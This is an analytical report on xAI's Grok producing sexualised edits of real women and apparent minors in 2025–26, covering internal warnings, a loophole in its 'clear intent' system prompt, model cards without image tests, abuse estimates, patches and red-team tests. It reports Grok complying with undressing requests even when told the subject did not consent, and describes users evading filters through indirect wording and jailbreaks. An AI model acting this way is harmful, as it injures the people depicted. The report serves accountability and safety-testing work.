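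They had better evidence for their criticism of the age check. On phones, the app asked for a birth year and preselected 2000, which would make the user an adult. On the web, it highlighted the button for people aged 18 or over. A stricter check would have kept more children away from sexual videos, but it would have done little to protect the people depicted, since adults can make NCII too.

RAINN, the largest US organisation against sexual violence, also published a warning, *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. In September, Business Insider reported that some xAI workers had encountered AI-generated CSAM. It had interviewed more than 30 current and former employees, 12 of whom described seeing explicit material that included users' requests for CSAM, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). Anyone at xAI who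 followed the news about Grok would therefore have seen both predictions of abuse and reports that some users were already attempting it.

### Accounts from inside xAI and X

The most detailed account of what xAI's managers knew is a Washington Post investigation published in February 2026. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking. Some of those interviewed spoke anonymously because they feared professional retaliation. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to detailed requests for comment.

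The number of sources varied from one finding to the next:

| Finding | Sources |
|---|---|
| In spring 2025, xAI asked staff who helped train Grok to sign a waiver accepting work with sexual and other disturbing material | Two former employees who received it, and a copy of the waiver |
| xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material, to avoid teaching Grok to make it | Three people |
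| xAI had changed that practice by summer 2025 | Two people |
| Managers or colleagues told a worker on the image generator that labelling AI-made nudes of people was fine | That worker |
| Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone | The same worker's estimate |
| X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities | Two people |
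| xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025 | Two people |
| X's safety staff had difficulty finding out which xAI team to contact | Two people |

The waiver is the best-documented item but the weakest evidence by itself, because a company that wants to block sexual images may also need people to look at them, and it is reasonable to warn those people. The former employees said the waiver alarmed some of the team, who took it as a sign that xAI would now make whatever attracted users.

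The change to the labelling rules is more revealing. Workers label examples of Grok's output so that xAI can improve it, and the old rule kept sexual examples out. Labelled nudes could also help train a classifier to block nudity, so the new rule may not have been meant to make Grok more permissive. But workers also described training Grok for sexual conversations, and the Post obtained instructions for Ani, one of Grok's companion characters, to be sexual and possessive. Together, this evidence suggests that xAI wanted Grok to produce more sexual material, at least in conversation.

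The 90% figure is uncertain because it is one worker's recollection, based on requests that xAI sent for labelling, which may not have been typical. The Post did not report what the worker counted as compliance, so a bikini and full nudity may both have qualified. Even at half that rate, Grok would still have often undressed people when users asked. The worker dated such requests to spring 2025, before Grok Imagine existed.

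Public evidence supports that timing. In June 2025, users pointed out that Grok was answering requests to undress or edit photographs of real women, and one X post about this drew more than 27 million views. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* also traces the practice to June or July. When the August coalition warned about what might happen if xAI let its video tool undress people in real photographs, some users were apparently already getting such edits from the Grok account on X.

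If the two sources are right, X's safety teams warned management about sexual images of children and celebrities, which was more specific than what Shane Jones told Microsoft in his first letters. The Post did not date or publish the warnings, so it is unclear which came before Grok Imagine and which were about later features.

X was also poorly prepared to catch the pictures afterwards. One person told the Post that X's filters could not handle a wave of AI-made nudity, and that its usual check for known CSAM would not automatically flag a newly edited picture.

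The small size of xAI's AI safety team is weaker evidence about its image safeguards than it may appear, because the team's job was to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons. A few senior leaders in product safety, AI safety and model behaviour had some responsibility for preventing other widespread harms. Still, rivals such as OpenAI had dozens of people on similar teams, and xAI was releasing much the same range of products.

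CNN had published a related account in January, Gold's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*. In it, a person with knowledge of xAI said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring." The same source said that at a meeting with xAI staff a few weeks before the scandal, Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine. A second source, with knowledge of X, said staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content, including with Musk. xAI sent CNN an automated reply that read "Legacy Media Lies."

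Around the time of the meeting, three xAI safety staff publicly announced that they were leaving. Vincent Stark was head of product safety, Norman Mu led the team for post-training and reasoning safety, and Alex Chen led training on Grok's personality and behaviour. CNN did not report why they left, and the timing alone does not show that they were protesting against Musk's views. Either way, xAI lost three of the people best placed to object to the risky feature it was about to launch.

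CNN's first source also doubted that xAI still used Thorn and Hive, two outside services that detect CSAM. Thorn confirmed that it no longer worked directly with X, and Hive did not respond. Sources at both companies said X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted publicly.

CNN and the Post may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were known to be different. The writer Ashley St. Clair, speaking on the record, told the Post that Musk often showed her messages in which he asked xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for bold and unapologetic. St. Clair has reasons to be critical, because she is in a custody dispute with Musk and was a target of abusive Grok images, but her account fits what he has said in public. In August he posted that "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies, such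 as VHS, succeed.

In November 2025, before the scandal, The Information reported that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. It also reported that staff worried specifically about Grok's image tool spreading illegal or harmful pictures.

### A system prompt that depended on clear intent

xAI published some of Grok's system prompts, which most companies keep private. A user called pre63, in *Safety Instructions*, posted a copy of the one for Grok 4. Its safety rules had priority over all other instructions, and they forbade Grok to help with requests that "clearly intend" to create or distribute CSAM, even fictional CSAM. They also told Grok to "assume good intent" and noted that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage.

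On paper, the two rules apply to different cases. The ban covers users whose intention is clear, and the assumption of good intent covers everyone else. But when someone asks for a sexualised picture of a "girl" and gives no age, Grok should assume under the second rule that the user means an adult, so the request does not show clear intent and the ban does not apply. In conversation, Grok could leave the person's age vague or ask about it, but an image model has to draw a face and a body, and it may draw a child. The picture would then sexualise a child even if the user meant an adult.

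Alex Georges, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in Belanger's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, a January 2026 Ars Technica article. Even an innocent request, such as one for an advertising picture of a girl learning to swim, could produce something harmful if the model's training linked such scenes with young-looking people and revealing clothes. Georges recommended checking the finished picture with separate systems, because the generator's biases cause part of the problem. His company sells safeguards of this kind, and he acknowledged that he did not know exactly how xAI's worked.

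xAI had a real problem to solve. Adults often call each other girls, and people of 18 and 19 are teenagers, so a chatbot that treated either word as proof of childhood would refuse many harmless requests. xAI could have kept the generous assumption for ordinary requests and reversed it for sexual ones. That would have cost some users a lawful picture of an adult, which is a small loss compared with making CSAM.

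The rules protected adults even less. The list of forbidden activities did not mention intimate images of real people made without their consent. xAI's prompt also instructed Grok not to "enforce additional content policies" and placed no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content. Read literally, these instructions meant that Grok should not apply xAI's own ban on pornographic likenesses. The same prompt told Grok that it could edit images on request.

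A written prompt is limited evidence of how a product behaves, as Tech Policy Press has argued. xAI also updated its published prompts by hand, and they did not always match the ones in use. Willison found that a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 was missing from the published history. Belanger did find the "good intent" wording in xAI's own files, which xAI had last updated about two months before the January article. But xAI had filters outside the prompt, and Grok Imagine had refused to sexualise children in The Verge's test. The prompt shows what xAI told Grok to treat as harmful, but not how often Grok made illegal images.

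### Model cards without image tests

xAI's model cards should be the best place to find out whether it had tested this. The company was slow to publish them; Fortune (2025) reported in July that Grok 4 had come out without a safety report. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, and others followed in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). Two more came after the scandal, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). None of the five reports a test of the pictures that Grok makes.

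| Model | Date of card | Harmful requests that the model answered | Results for generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 0–1% | None |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 0–1% | None |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 0–7% | None |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 0–2% | None |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 1.1% overall, 0.0% for child safety | None |

The ranges for the first four models include tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. In the main test, xAI sent each model written requests and had another model judge whether it refused. This can show whether Grok will explain how to commit a crime, but not what Grok Imagine will draw or whether its video tool will undress someone after a harmless prompt.

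The tests also followed xAI's own list of serious crimes. In the Grok 4 Fast model card, that list has 12 entries and closely matches the one in the system prompt. It includes CSAM, the sexual exploitation of children and the solicitation of children, but not non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of adults. A model could therefore have earned a perfect score while complying with requests to undress any adult in an image.

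Even the figures for written requests were less reliable than they appeared. In the Grok 4 card, xAI said it had translated its harmful test requests into several languages. Three months later it disclosed that, because of an error, its earlier cards had reported results for English only. When it tested Grok 4.1 in all six languages, the model answered 5% or 7% of harmful requests without a jailbreak, depending on whether it reasoned first. xAI deserves credit for disclosing the error, but until November outsiders had reason to believe Grok refused almost everything harmful in every language tested.

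In its 2025 cards, xAI mentions an input filter for CSAM but does not report how well it worked. In November it published error rates only for its biology and chemistry filters. The biology filter missed 3% of plain requests and 20% of those containing a prompt injection, which is text meant to override a system's instructions. The chemistry filter missed 0% and 12%, respectively. If the CSAM filter had a similar weakness, determined users could have got past it fairly often.

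The April 2026 card is the most surprising because xAI published it three months after the scandal. It says Grok 4.20 could use Grok Imagine to make pictures on X and Grok's own website, and it reports tests on subjects such as deception, hacking and biological weapons. Outside evaluators had tested an early version with "a focus on catastrophic risk". In July xAI published a separate child-safety result for Grok 4.5, but that model works mainly in text. It can read pictures, but the card does not describe it as making them.

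xAI may have tested Grok Imagine privately. But OpenAI had published failure rates for sexual images, and even Google had at least listed its methods. Nor did xAI abandon its reliance on intent. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, still describes its most basic safeguard against malicious use as training and instructing models to decline requests that show "clear intent".

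### Musk's limits

In January 2026, with the scandal under way, Musk said that Grok should let users in the United States who turned on its adult settings see "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", much as in an R-rated film. He said it should refuse to make anything illegal in a given country or state. He added that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce unexpected results, which xAI would fix immediately.

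Offering adult content is not reckless by itself, provided the company can keep real people and children out of it. A nude picture of an invented adult does not violate anyone's consent, and X already allowed pornography.

But Musk's rule is much harder to enforce than a ban on nudity. A company that bans all nudity can rely mainly on a nudity detector, while xAI also has to judge whether the person in each picture is real and whether she is an adult. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider in 2025 that a company without a hard line against unpleasant content would face "a more complex problem with more gray areas". So xAI published no image testing even though it needed more than its stricter rivals.

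Relying on the law also leaves some victims without protection. If a state bans sharing a fake nude but not making one, or if its law covers nude images but not images in a bikini, Grok can make the picture without breaking Musk's rule. The reporter who generated the Swift video in August 2025 used only an ordinary prompt and a setting from xAI's own menu, so hacking cannot explain that video.

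## Grok's photo editing on X: the abuse and the patches

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. Over the next two weeks, Grok published millions of sexualised images, many of them edited photographs of real women. X and xAI responded with a series of patches, which worked better on Grok's public account than in its app and on its website.

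### One reply under someone else's photograph

The button made editing easier, but most of the abuse came through @Grok, an account xAI runs on X that users can tag in any conversation. Users had been able to ask it to edit pictures since about April 2025, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). In July 2025 xAI switched to a model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable after an edit. @Grok posted its edits straight into the public thread, whereas the December button sent users to Grok's website, where they could edit a picture and then download it or post it themselves.

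Grok let a man undress a woman in a photograph on X just by typing a reply under her post. It was free, and the edited picture appeared where her friends and followers were already reading. Without this feature, he would have had to save her picture, find a tool to edit it, upload it and publish the result somewhere.

Most people who tagged Grok were replying to someone else. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European research group AI Forensics, covered 50,000 posts that mentioned the account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of all the mentions were requests for images. Among users who made these requests and showed a face in their profile picture, 83% appeared to be men, based on software estimates of gender.

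*Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg article republished by The Star, describes the case of a 23-year-old student who had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend at a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another had it replace the bikini with something much smaller. She and her friends reported the images to X but received no answer, and the images were still online when Bloomberg published the article. A costume performer tried blocking Grok and posting a notice that she did not consent to edits, but neither worked.

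X's usual check for known CSAM could not catch these newly made pictures, because it compares files with lists of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that its assessors examine a picture and record details such as the child's age before they create the hash that companies use to block copies. Nobody has assessed a picture that Grok has just made, so it has no hash. The original photograph is usually an ordinary one that would never be on a list. Once an assessor has seen a picture, its hash can stop people from sharing it again, but only a classifier that examines the picture itself can stop it the first time.

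xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that it had filtered both requests and finished images before the scandal, and gave classifiers that look for key words such as "child" as an example. A keyword check is little help when a user replies to a 13-year-old's selfie without mentioning her age.

### How many images Grok made

The Grok account's image output surged a week after the button appeared. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body added to it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, for The New York Times, that the account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, a fourteenfold increase. The timing suggests that his posts did more than the button to increase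 the account's output, though the trend was already spreading. The count excludes pictures that users made on Grok's website and kept private.

The best-known estimate of the number of sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that Musk unsuccessfully sued in 2023 over earlier research. The New York Times made its own estimate, and the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted a single day's images for Bloomberg.

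| Estimate | Period | Images examined | Share sexualised | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Random sample of 20,000 | 65% | 3.0 million, about 23,000 of them appearing to show children |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | 525,000 posted on 1–7 January | At least 41%, counting only images of women | 1.8 million |
| Oh | 24 hours on 5–6 January | Images posted by @Grok | 85% of Grok's images overall | 6,700 an hour |
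| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000, not a random sample | 53% showed people in minimal attire | None |

The percentages differ partly because the researchers counted different things. CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, people in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, and sexual fluids. It did not look at the prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so a picture of an invented woman in swimwear would count, as would one that a user had made of herself. The 3 million estimate covers all sexualised images, so the number that were NCII must be lower. It was probably still very large, because many users were replying to other people's posts. Public figures appeared in only 6% of Bouchaud's images, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

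Sampling error hardly affects CCDH's total. CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, so the margin of error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. Mistakes by the AI tool that sorted the images matter more. The only figure for the tool's accuracy comes from a minor news site's *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), which gives it an F1 score of 95%. An F1 score combines the share of flagged images that really were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool found. If all the tool's mistakes went in one direction, the true total could be as low as 2.7 million or as high as 3.3 million.

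The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images, each representing about 231 on X. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH checked apparent minors by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*, but it is hard to judge the age of someone in an AI-edited picture. In Bouchaud's sample, about 2% of images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger, many of them fully clothed. A manual check found 30 young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. CCDH used a broader definition, however, and covered more of the peak. Some of the children in Bouchaud's sample looked younger than five.

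Oh's hourly figure is the lowest of the four, although it looks the most dramatic. CCDH's total works out at about 11,400 sexualised images an hour and the Times's at about 8,300. If Oh's 85% applied to the same day, Grok was posting fewer than 8,000 images an hour in total, while the Times's count averages about 20,000. Either that day was fairly quiet or Oh's collection missed many images.

By Oh's count, the five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 new ones an hour. That makes X by far the largest public source, but it does not show that Grok made more nudified images than all other tools combined. The undressing services that Graphika counted in 2023 had millions of visitors, and their users could keep the results private.

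### The patches and what testers found

X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that they learned of the abuse on 28 December and immediately began searching for pictures that broke their rules. That day, the Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls, apparently aged 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. Grok generates its own posts, so the apology may not have come from anyone at xAI. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that the company at first called this an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards".

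It was not isolated, since about half of the images in Bouchaud's sample for that week showed people in minimal attire. On 2 January Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that Grok had published pictures of minors in minimal clothing, apparently against xAI's policy. X had removed only some of them.

X's safety team first responded officially on 3 January. It promised to remove illegal material and suspend the accounts responsible but announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Musk wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Oh made the hourly count two days later, so the threat had evidently not stopped the abuse. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample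 were still accessible on X, and some images that X had removed from posts could still be opened through their direct web addresses.

The first noticeable restriction came on 8 January (9 January in some accounts), when X limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers. This greatly reduced the number of images. But Futurism (2026) noted that subscribers could still undress people, and everyone else could use the Grok website for free. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that the site would make nudified images, including of minors, without a login or a bank card. On 9 January the Centre's analysts found two ways around the restrictions in 15 minutes.

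AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had not changed their behavior, the paywall alone would have left @Grok posting about three times as many images a day as before Musk's posts.

xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that it made a second change on 8 January, when it stopped @Grok from answering requests for sexualised images of identifiable people. Futurism's account for the following day contradicts this, at least as a description of what the block achieved. Other evidence partly supports xAI. AI Forensics found that people in minimal attire appeared in less than 10% of @Grok's images on 13 and 14 January, down from about half at the end of December. X did not announce a block on such edits until late on 14 January, so xAI may well have been tightening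 its filters before then. The paywall could also have contributed if the remaining users wanted different pictures.

In the announcement, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. DW reported that the block covered all users, including subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating pictures of people in bikinis or underwear in places where such pictures were illegal, but it did not list those places.

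The new block did not work reliably at first. The next day The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that it was not yet in effect, and Peters (2026), writing for The Verge, found it was still easy to get sexualised edits of real people. By 22 January it was working better. Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits without their consent. The block seems to have been a filter that recognised certain garments.

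The Verge later found that Grok still undressed men. A reporter uploaded photos of himself, and Grok removed his clothes for free in the app, the chatbot on X and the website, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. xAI has not explained the difference, but it may have trained or tuned its new filters mostly on pictures of women because most of the victims were women.

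More fundamentally, blocking by location depends on where the user is, so it doesn't protect a woman in a country that bans such images from a user in a country that allows them.

The worst material came from Grok's separate app and website. The website produced full nudity and sexual acts, which AI Forensics described as far more explicit than anything @Grok posted on X. The group examined 2,000 user conversations there, and the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Many of the pictures may have shown invented adults, which xAI allowed, but some appeared to show minors. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported an Internet Watch Foundation finding that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

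xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that on 14 January it had extended its new blocks to the app, the website and the private chatbot on X. Eight days later the Times reported that X's restrictions did not cover the app or the website. The two statements are compatible if xAI installed blocks that rarely worked, which is roughly what Reuters found when it tested the chatbot.

### The Reuters test

Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, tested Grok for Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. They gave it photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed, and asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented stories in which the subject was a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

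In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok made sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, according to The Independent, which carried the article in full, the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In 17 of the 45, they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. One reporter in London told Grok that a colleague had been abused as a child and did not consent. Grok made the images, and it made more when the reporter said the man had seen them and was crying.

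Reuters ran the second round on 27 and 28 January, after asking xAI for comment. Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. The failure rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with batches this small, the drop could easily be chance. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything, and xAI did not answer its questions.

Even the unsuccessful requests offer little evidence of a working safeguard. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it did not respond, drew people who did not look like the ones in the photographs, or gave a generic error, which only encourages the user to try again.

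Reuters gave the same or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every one. WIRED had got bikini edits from ChatGPT and Gemini in December, but requests that openly mention the lack of consent are easier to refuse, which makes Grok's result worse.

The reporters chose their prompts to find failures, so the 82% figure does not describe everyday use. They also tested the chatbot rather than Grok's public account, which Reuters acknowledged was no longer producing such images on the same scale.

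### From March to July 2026

In March, X told the Privacy Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it did not give the starting number. AI Forensics, measuring from outside the company, had found a larger drop of more than four-fifths in the share of images showing people in minimal attire. The two may have counted different things, since a bikini picture does not necessarily break X's rules. xAI gave no figures for the app and website, and said it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made there.

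xAI later added more safeguards. It told the Commissioner that it had improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove or alter clothing, and that it was testing a system that would take the context of a request into account. It also stopped non-paying users from making images and videos in the Imagine section of its app and website, although they could still make a limited number in the chat section. In June the Commissioner accepted that these layers existed but found that the companies had not shown that they worked.

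That month WIRED reported that its journalists had gone through hundreds of public links shared by users from Grok's website and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women and a US congresswoman, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some showed nudity or sexual acts, and others showed a giant man holding the women captive. xAI and X did not answer WIRED's questions but removed the material soon afterwards. In April X had said that it prohibited users from making explicit deepfakes without consent or using its tools to undress real people.

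These findings don't give a failure rate. Grok keeps creations private unless the user shares them, so the links may be a small part of what people made. The pages also had no dates, so some of the pictures could predate the January patches, although users had posted some of the links on X only days earlier.

WIRED also tried the giant-man prompts on other chatbots. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them, while Gemini refused one and carried out another. Researchers told WIRED that Grok's new filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. Users on Reddit and deepfake forums were also complaining about tighter moderation, which is fairly good evidence that the filters had some effect. Henry Ajder, who has tracked sexual deepfakes for nearly a decade, still thought Grok was below the standard of the mainstream tools.

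### Whether users had to evade anything

X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately got around their safeguards by using innocent-sounding words to get explicit images. They also argued that users bear primary responsibility for what they make. Some users did disguise their requests, but most of the abusive requests in December and January did not look disguised, which suggests that evasion was not the main cause.

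AI Forensics found that Grok carried out simple, direct requests, so users did not need to circumvent anything. "Bikini", "clothing" and "remove" were among the most common words in the requests Bouchaud collected. In one thread, a teenager posted a picture of herself with a harmless request, and strangers then asked Grok for increasingly degrading versions, including an explicitly sexual one. Grok complied each time. The Reuters reporters openly stated their intentions to Grok.

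The abuse also seems too widespread to be the work of a small group of determined attackers. About 8,500 users requested the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample, an average of fewer than three each, and more than half of the images showed people in minimal attire. A filter that some users have learned to evade should still stop most of the others, so it would be surprising if its failures made up half of the images Grok published.

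Users who asked for bikini pictures may have had few safeguards to evade. xAI's policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, and a bikini edit is not clearly pornographic. X did not announce a specific block on such edits until 14 January, two weeks after Musk had shared a picture of himself in a bikini. The companies' explanation is more plausible for the most explicit images on X, which the existing filters should have caught. Even then, a working check on the finished pictures could have blocked them.

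Evasion explains more of what happened after the patches. By June, according to WIRED, users who wanted explicit material often described it indirectly, without explicit words, as people do when a filter blocks obvious requests. In July, researchers at the security company Mindgard used a fairly simple jailbreak to get sexual and violent images from both Grok and ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

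X and xAI say they knew about the abuse on 28 December and introduced their first technical restrictions on 8 January. That 11-day delay is harder to blame on users. CCDH's estimate of 3 million images covers almost exactly the same period.

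## What testing before launch could have caught

X and xAI took 11 days to restrict Grok's edits after learning of the abuse, but two employees with test accounts could have found the problem in an afternoon. One could have posted a photograph of herself on X, and the other could have replied asking Grok to put her in a bikini. Most of the failures at the other companies would have been about as easy to find. For each one, the table gives what people already knew and a simple test that would probably have exposed it.

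| Product | Failure | Test that would have exposed it | Known before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Designer, 2023 | Women in underwear in pictures of car accidents | Repeated harmless prompts | Partly: OpenAI had disclosed the model's tendency |
| Gemini, February 2024 | Wrong people in historical scenes; refusals of harmless requests | A small set of plain requests | No public sign of it |
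| ChatGPT and Gemini photo editing, 2025 | Clothed women edited into bikinis | A small set of plain requests, with uploaded photographs | Partly: a Google shopping tool had a similar fault |
| Meta's celebrity chatbots, 2025 | Intimate pictures of the celebrities | Plain requests to the finished characters | Partly: staff had objected to romantic characters, but not to pictures |
| Grok Imagine, August 2025 | Topless video of a Taylor Swift lookalike from a harmless prompt | Repeated harmless prompts, with every menu setting | Partly: an employee had advertised nudity |
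| Sora 2, September 2025 | Copyrighted characters and dead celebrities in degrading videos | Review of the written rules | Yes, for the characters: OpenAI had debated the rule |
| Grok on X, December 2025 | Undressed women in public replies | Test of the whole product, including public posting | Yes: press reports since May 2025 |
| Grok's paywall on X, January 2026 | Free image generation still open elsewhere | Check of every route to the same model | Unclear: journalists reported it within a day |
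| Muse Image, July 2026 | Pictures of strangers made from their Instagram accounts | Review of the written rules | Yes: the feature worked as designed |

### Problems the companies already knew about

More testing would have added little for Grok on X, Sora's characters and Muse Image. The companies already had the information and did not act on it. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos* describes a May 2025 investigation that found Grok was undressing people on request and posting the pictures publicly. Grok then began to refuse such requests, but users were getting the edits again by that summer.

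Software companies use regression tests to catch faults that return. They keep every request that once exposed a fault and send it again after each change. xAI had obvious occasions to do this in July, when it switched to a better image model, and in December, when it added the edit button. It probably either skipped the tests or launched despite the results.

Reviewing the written rules takes even less work, because nobody has to generate a picture. A reviewer of Muse Image needed only to ask whether the people in the tagged accounts had agreed. A review would also have shown that xAI's list of forbidden activities left out NCII of adults. But a review helps only if the company is willing to change the rule. OpenAI had discussed Sora's copyright opt-out at length and launched with it anyway, and several departments at Meta had approved the standards that allowed romantic conversations with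 children.

### Testing the finished product

A company can test its image model thoroughly and still miss a fault in the product built around it. Meta's ordinary assistant might well have refused a tester who asked for a lingerie picture of a named actress. The failure appeared when a chatbot was playing the actress and the user asked for a picture of "yourself".

Testers also needed to check what happened after Grok made a picture. X already has to report such risks to the EU, so it had reason to check. A test with two staff accounts would have shown that the edited picture appeared directly under the woman's own post. It could also have shown whether blocking Grok protected her and how long X took to answer her complaint. These factors largely determined how much harm each picture did, but a failure rate doesn't measure them.

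Testers also have to try every way users can reach the same model. When X put @Grok's image tools behind a paywall, the separate Grok app still made pictures for free, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January.

Common Sense Media had a better design for such a check. Its testers used accounts for ages 13 to 17 to try Grok in the app, on the website and through its account on X. They found that the X account had weaker rules than the app on stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories. AI Forensics had found the opposite for sexual images, where the worst material came from the app and website. A company therefore can't test only the riskiest-looking route and assume that the others are safer. Common Sense Media also got sexualised images with the app's Kids Mode switched on. On 15 January, the day after X announced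 its block on revealing edits, its testers could still make them fairly easily from a free account.

### How many requests a test needs

If a product carries out a share *p* of forbidden requests, a tester who sends *n* of them has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing at least one failure. At a failure rate of 80%, close to what Reuters found in its first round with Grok, two requests have a 96% chance of exposing the problem. The tester would miss it only if the product refused both, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

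Rarer failures need far larger tests:

| True failure rate | Requests needed for at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even the largest of these tests is cheap. Yang and colleagues paid about $65 to run 5,940 edits through one of OpenAI's smaller image models, which took 29 hours, and $232 to run them through Google's first Nano Banana, which took 10 hours. At those prices, 2,995 edits would cost about $33 or $117. Someone would still have to look at the pictures, or check a classifier's judgments of them, so staff time would cost more than the images.

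A product that passes every test can still have a failure rate above zero. Under the "rule of three", a common shortcut, a tester who sees no failures in *n* requests can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. The rule works because a product with a failure rate of 3/n has only about a 5% chance of passing all *n* requests. After 100 clean results, the failure rate could still be 3%, and after 3,000 it could still be 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that receives 10,000 abusive requests a day would produce ten abusive pictures a day.

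These calculations assume that the requests are independent and resemble what users will send. A tester learns little more from ten near-copies of one request than from the first. Yang and colleagues tried unsafe wording that OpenAI's editor always refused. A tester who had tried only that wording would have thought the editor was perfect.

Prompts that seem harmless are harder to test because the tester doesn't know which ones will produce harmful images. If one in 100 of Copilot Designer's car-accident pictures had included a woman in underwear, a tester would have needed to generate 299 car-accident pictures for a 95% chance of seeing one. The tester would also have needed to think of trying car accidents. Prompts from a product's early users can help testers find subjects they might not think of. In 2023, OpenAI used 500 prompts from early users to check whether DALL-E 3 would draw famous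 faces.

### Whether a patch worked

The same arithmetic applies when a company says it has fixed a problem. In the Reuters test, which the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports in full, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month, which looks like an improvement.

If Grok did not change between the two rounds, they can be combined into one failure rate of 74 in 98, or 75.5%. With batches of 55 and 43, chance alone would typically move the difference between the rounds by about 8.8 percentage points (the standard error). The observed difference was 14.4 points, or 1.64 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 10% of the time. That is a p-value of about 0.10, above the 0.05 cutoff researchers usually use. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better,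 gives about 0.15.

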